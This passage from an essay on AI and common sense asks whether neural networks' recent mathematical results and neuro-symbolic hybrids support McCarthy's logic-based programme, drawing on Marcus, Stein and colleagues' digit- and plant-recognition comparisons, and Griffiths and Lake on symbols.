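TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that the proof passed a check in Lean, but in late October experts were only starting to work out what it meant. The new algorithms could easily be too slow to be useful at any practical size, and industrial solvers already do far better than the worst case. Even so, a neural network would have supplied a new idea about logical inference.

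### Why this is not yet a theory of common sense

More compute can apparently produce some insights. In a waiting-time model, the yearly chance of an insight may therefore now rise with spending on compute, at least for problems like open conjectures. Whether it also rises for the ideas that logic-based AGI lacks depends on how similar finding those ideas is to resolving an open conjecture.

McCarthy's problems differ from the benchmark's most obviously in having no exact statement. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt's view that discovering the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. McCarthy wanted a general notion of secrecy that would cover surprise presents and much else. Nobody can give a model that task as a sentence to prove or disprove, because the model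 would have to choose the sentences itself.

There are signs that models can pose questions too. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suspected that the model had come up with them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. But mathematical questions start from exact definitions that people have refined for centuries, and common sense has no comparable definitions.

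The other difference is feedback. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* summarises comments by Gary Marcus, who praised Astra's mathematics but warned that the subject offers right-or-wrong answers and endless artificial practice, which most real decisions don't. A theory of secrecy can be consistent and still useless. One could test it on thousands of stories to see whether its conclusions match people's, and a network might well find the next Yale shooting problem in an afternoon instead of six years. That seems the most promising way to use compute here, although it would measure only how well a theory handles the stories somebody thought of.

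A neural network that could write down a working theory of common sense would need to understand common sense extremely well, so it might already be an AGI or close to it. In that case, logic-based AGI would arrive second, as a product of the neural system.

### Do hybrids vindicate symbolic AI?

A neuro-symbolic system joins a neural network to explicit symbols, such as a program or a proof checker. AlphaProof is a clear example. Marcus, who had argued for such combinations for decades, claimed in 2025 that the success of models that write and run their own code vindicated neuro-symbolic AI. If a model is bad at long multiplication but reliable when it writes a program to do it, the program provides reliability that the network lacks on its own. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon, attributed companies' interest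 in mathematics to a belief that general intelligence requires both the insights of machine learning and the precision of mathematics.

Stein and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether it is still worth training a network specifically to work with a symbolic program. In one of their tasks, a network reads five handwritten digits and a program adds them up. In traditional neuro-symbolic training, the network learns only from whether the total is right. The alternative is to have a large general-purpose model, with no extra training, read the digits and pass its answers to the same program.

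| Task | Better method | Lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | Special training | 11 |
| Evaluating handwritten arithmetic | Special training | 25 |
| Identifying plants from leaves | Special training | 31 |
| Answering questions about pictures of objects | General model | 15 |
| Working out family relationships from text | General model | 39 |

The specially trained networks still did better on three of the five tasks, but their advantage shrank as the general models got larger. Some of that advantage is also less impressive than it looks, because a network can get the right answer from a wrong reading of its input. If it reads the digits 3 and 5 as 4 and 4, the total is still 8, so training rewards the mistake. On the plant task, Stein and colleagues asked people about cases where the specially trained network had named the right plant and the general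 model hadn't. Most of them disagreed with the specially trained network about the edges and shapes of the leaves. The general models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may well be smaller by now.

This doesn't refute Marcus, because both versions keep the program. Stein and colleagues want to retain it for its reliability and replace only the special training. But their result does undermine the idea that progress depends on inventing ways to train the two halves together. If a large general model plus ordinary Python is usually enough, most improvements in hybrids will come from the same compute and data that improve networks.

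*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) weakens another argument for symbols, the long-held view among philosophers and psychologists that the mind needs symbolic machinery to combine familiar parts in new ways. Neural networks now do this about as well as people on many tests, though small changes in wording can still cause errors. These networks learned from language and computer code, which are symbolic systems that people made. Even if they don't need symbols inside them, they would have learned much less without symbols in their training data.

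Marcus has a good case if vindicating symbolic AI means showing that neural networks benefit from exact tools. McCarthy's programme was more ambitious, because he wanted AI systems to represent their knowledge in logic and use logic to choose their actions. In AlphaProof, logic provides the rules and the means of checking proofs, while the neural network guides the search. A hybrid would support McCarthy's position only if deleting its logical knowledge base removed most of its common sense, and none of the leading systems of 2026 is known to work that way.

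Sun expects symbols to survive mainly as an interface for telling systems what we want when we can't follow their internal workings. FrontierMath Erdős already divides the work roughly this way. Bloom could read and correct a formal statement a few lines long, and Lean could confirm the proof without anyone understanding it. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out about Astra's earlier results, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question people were asking.
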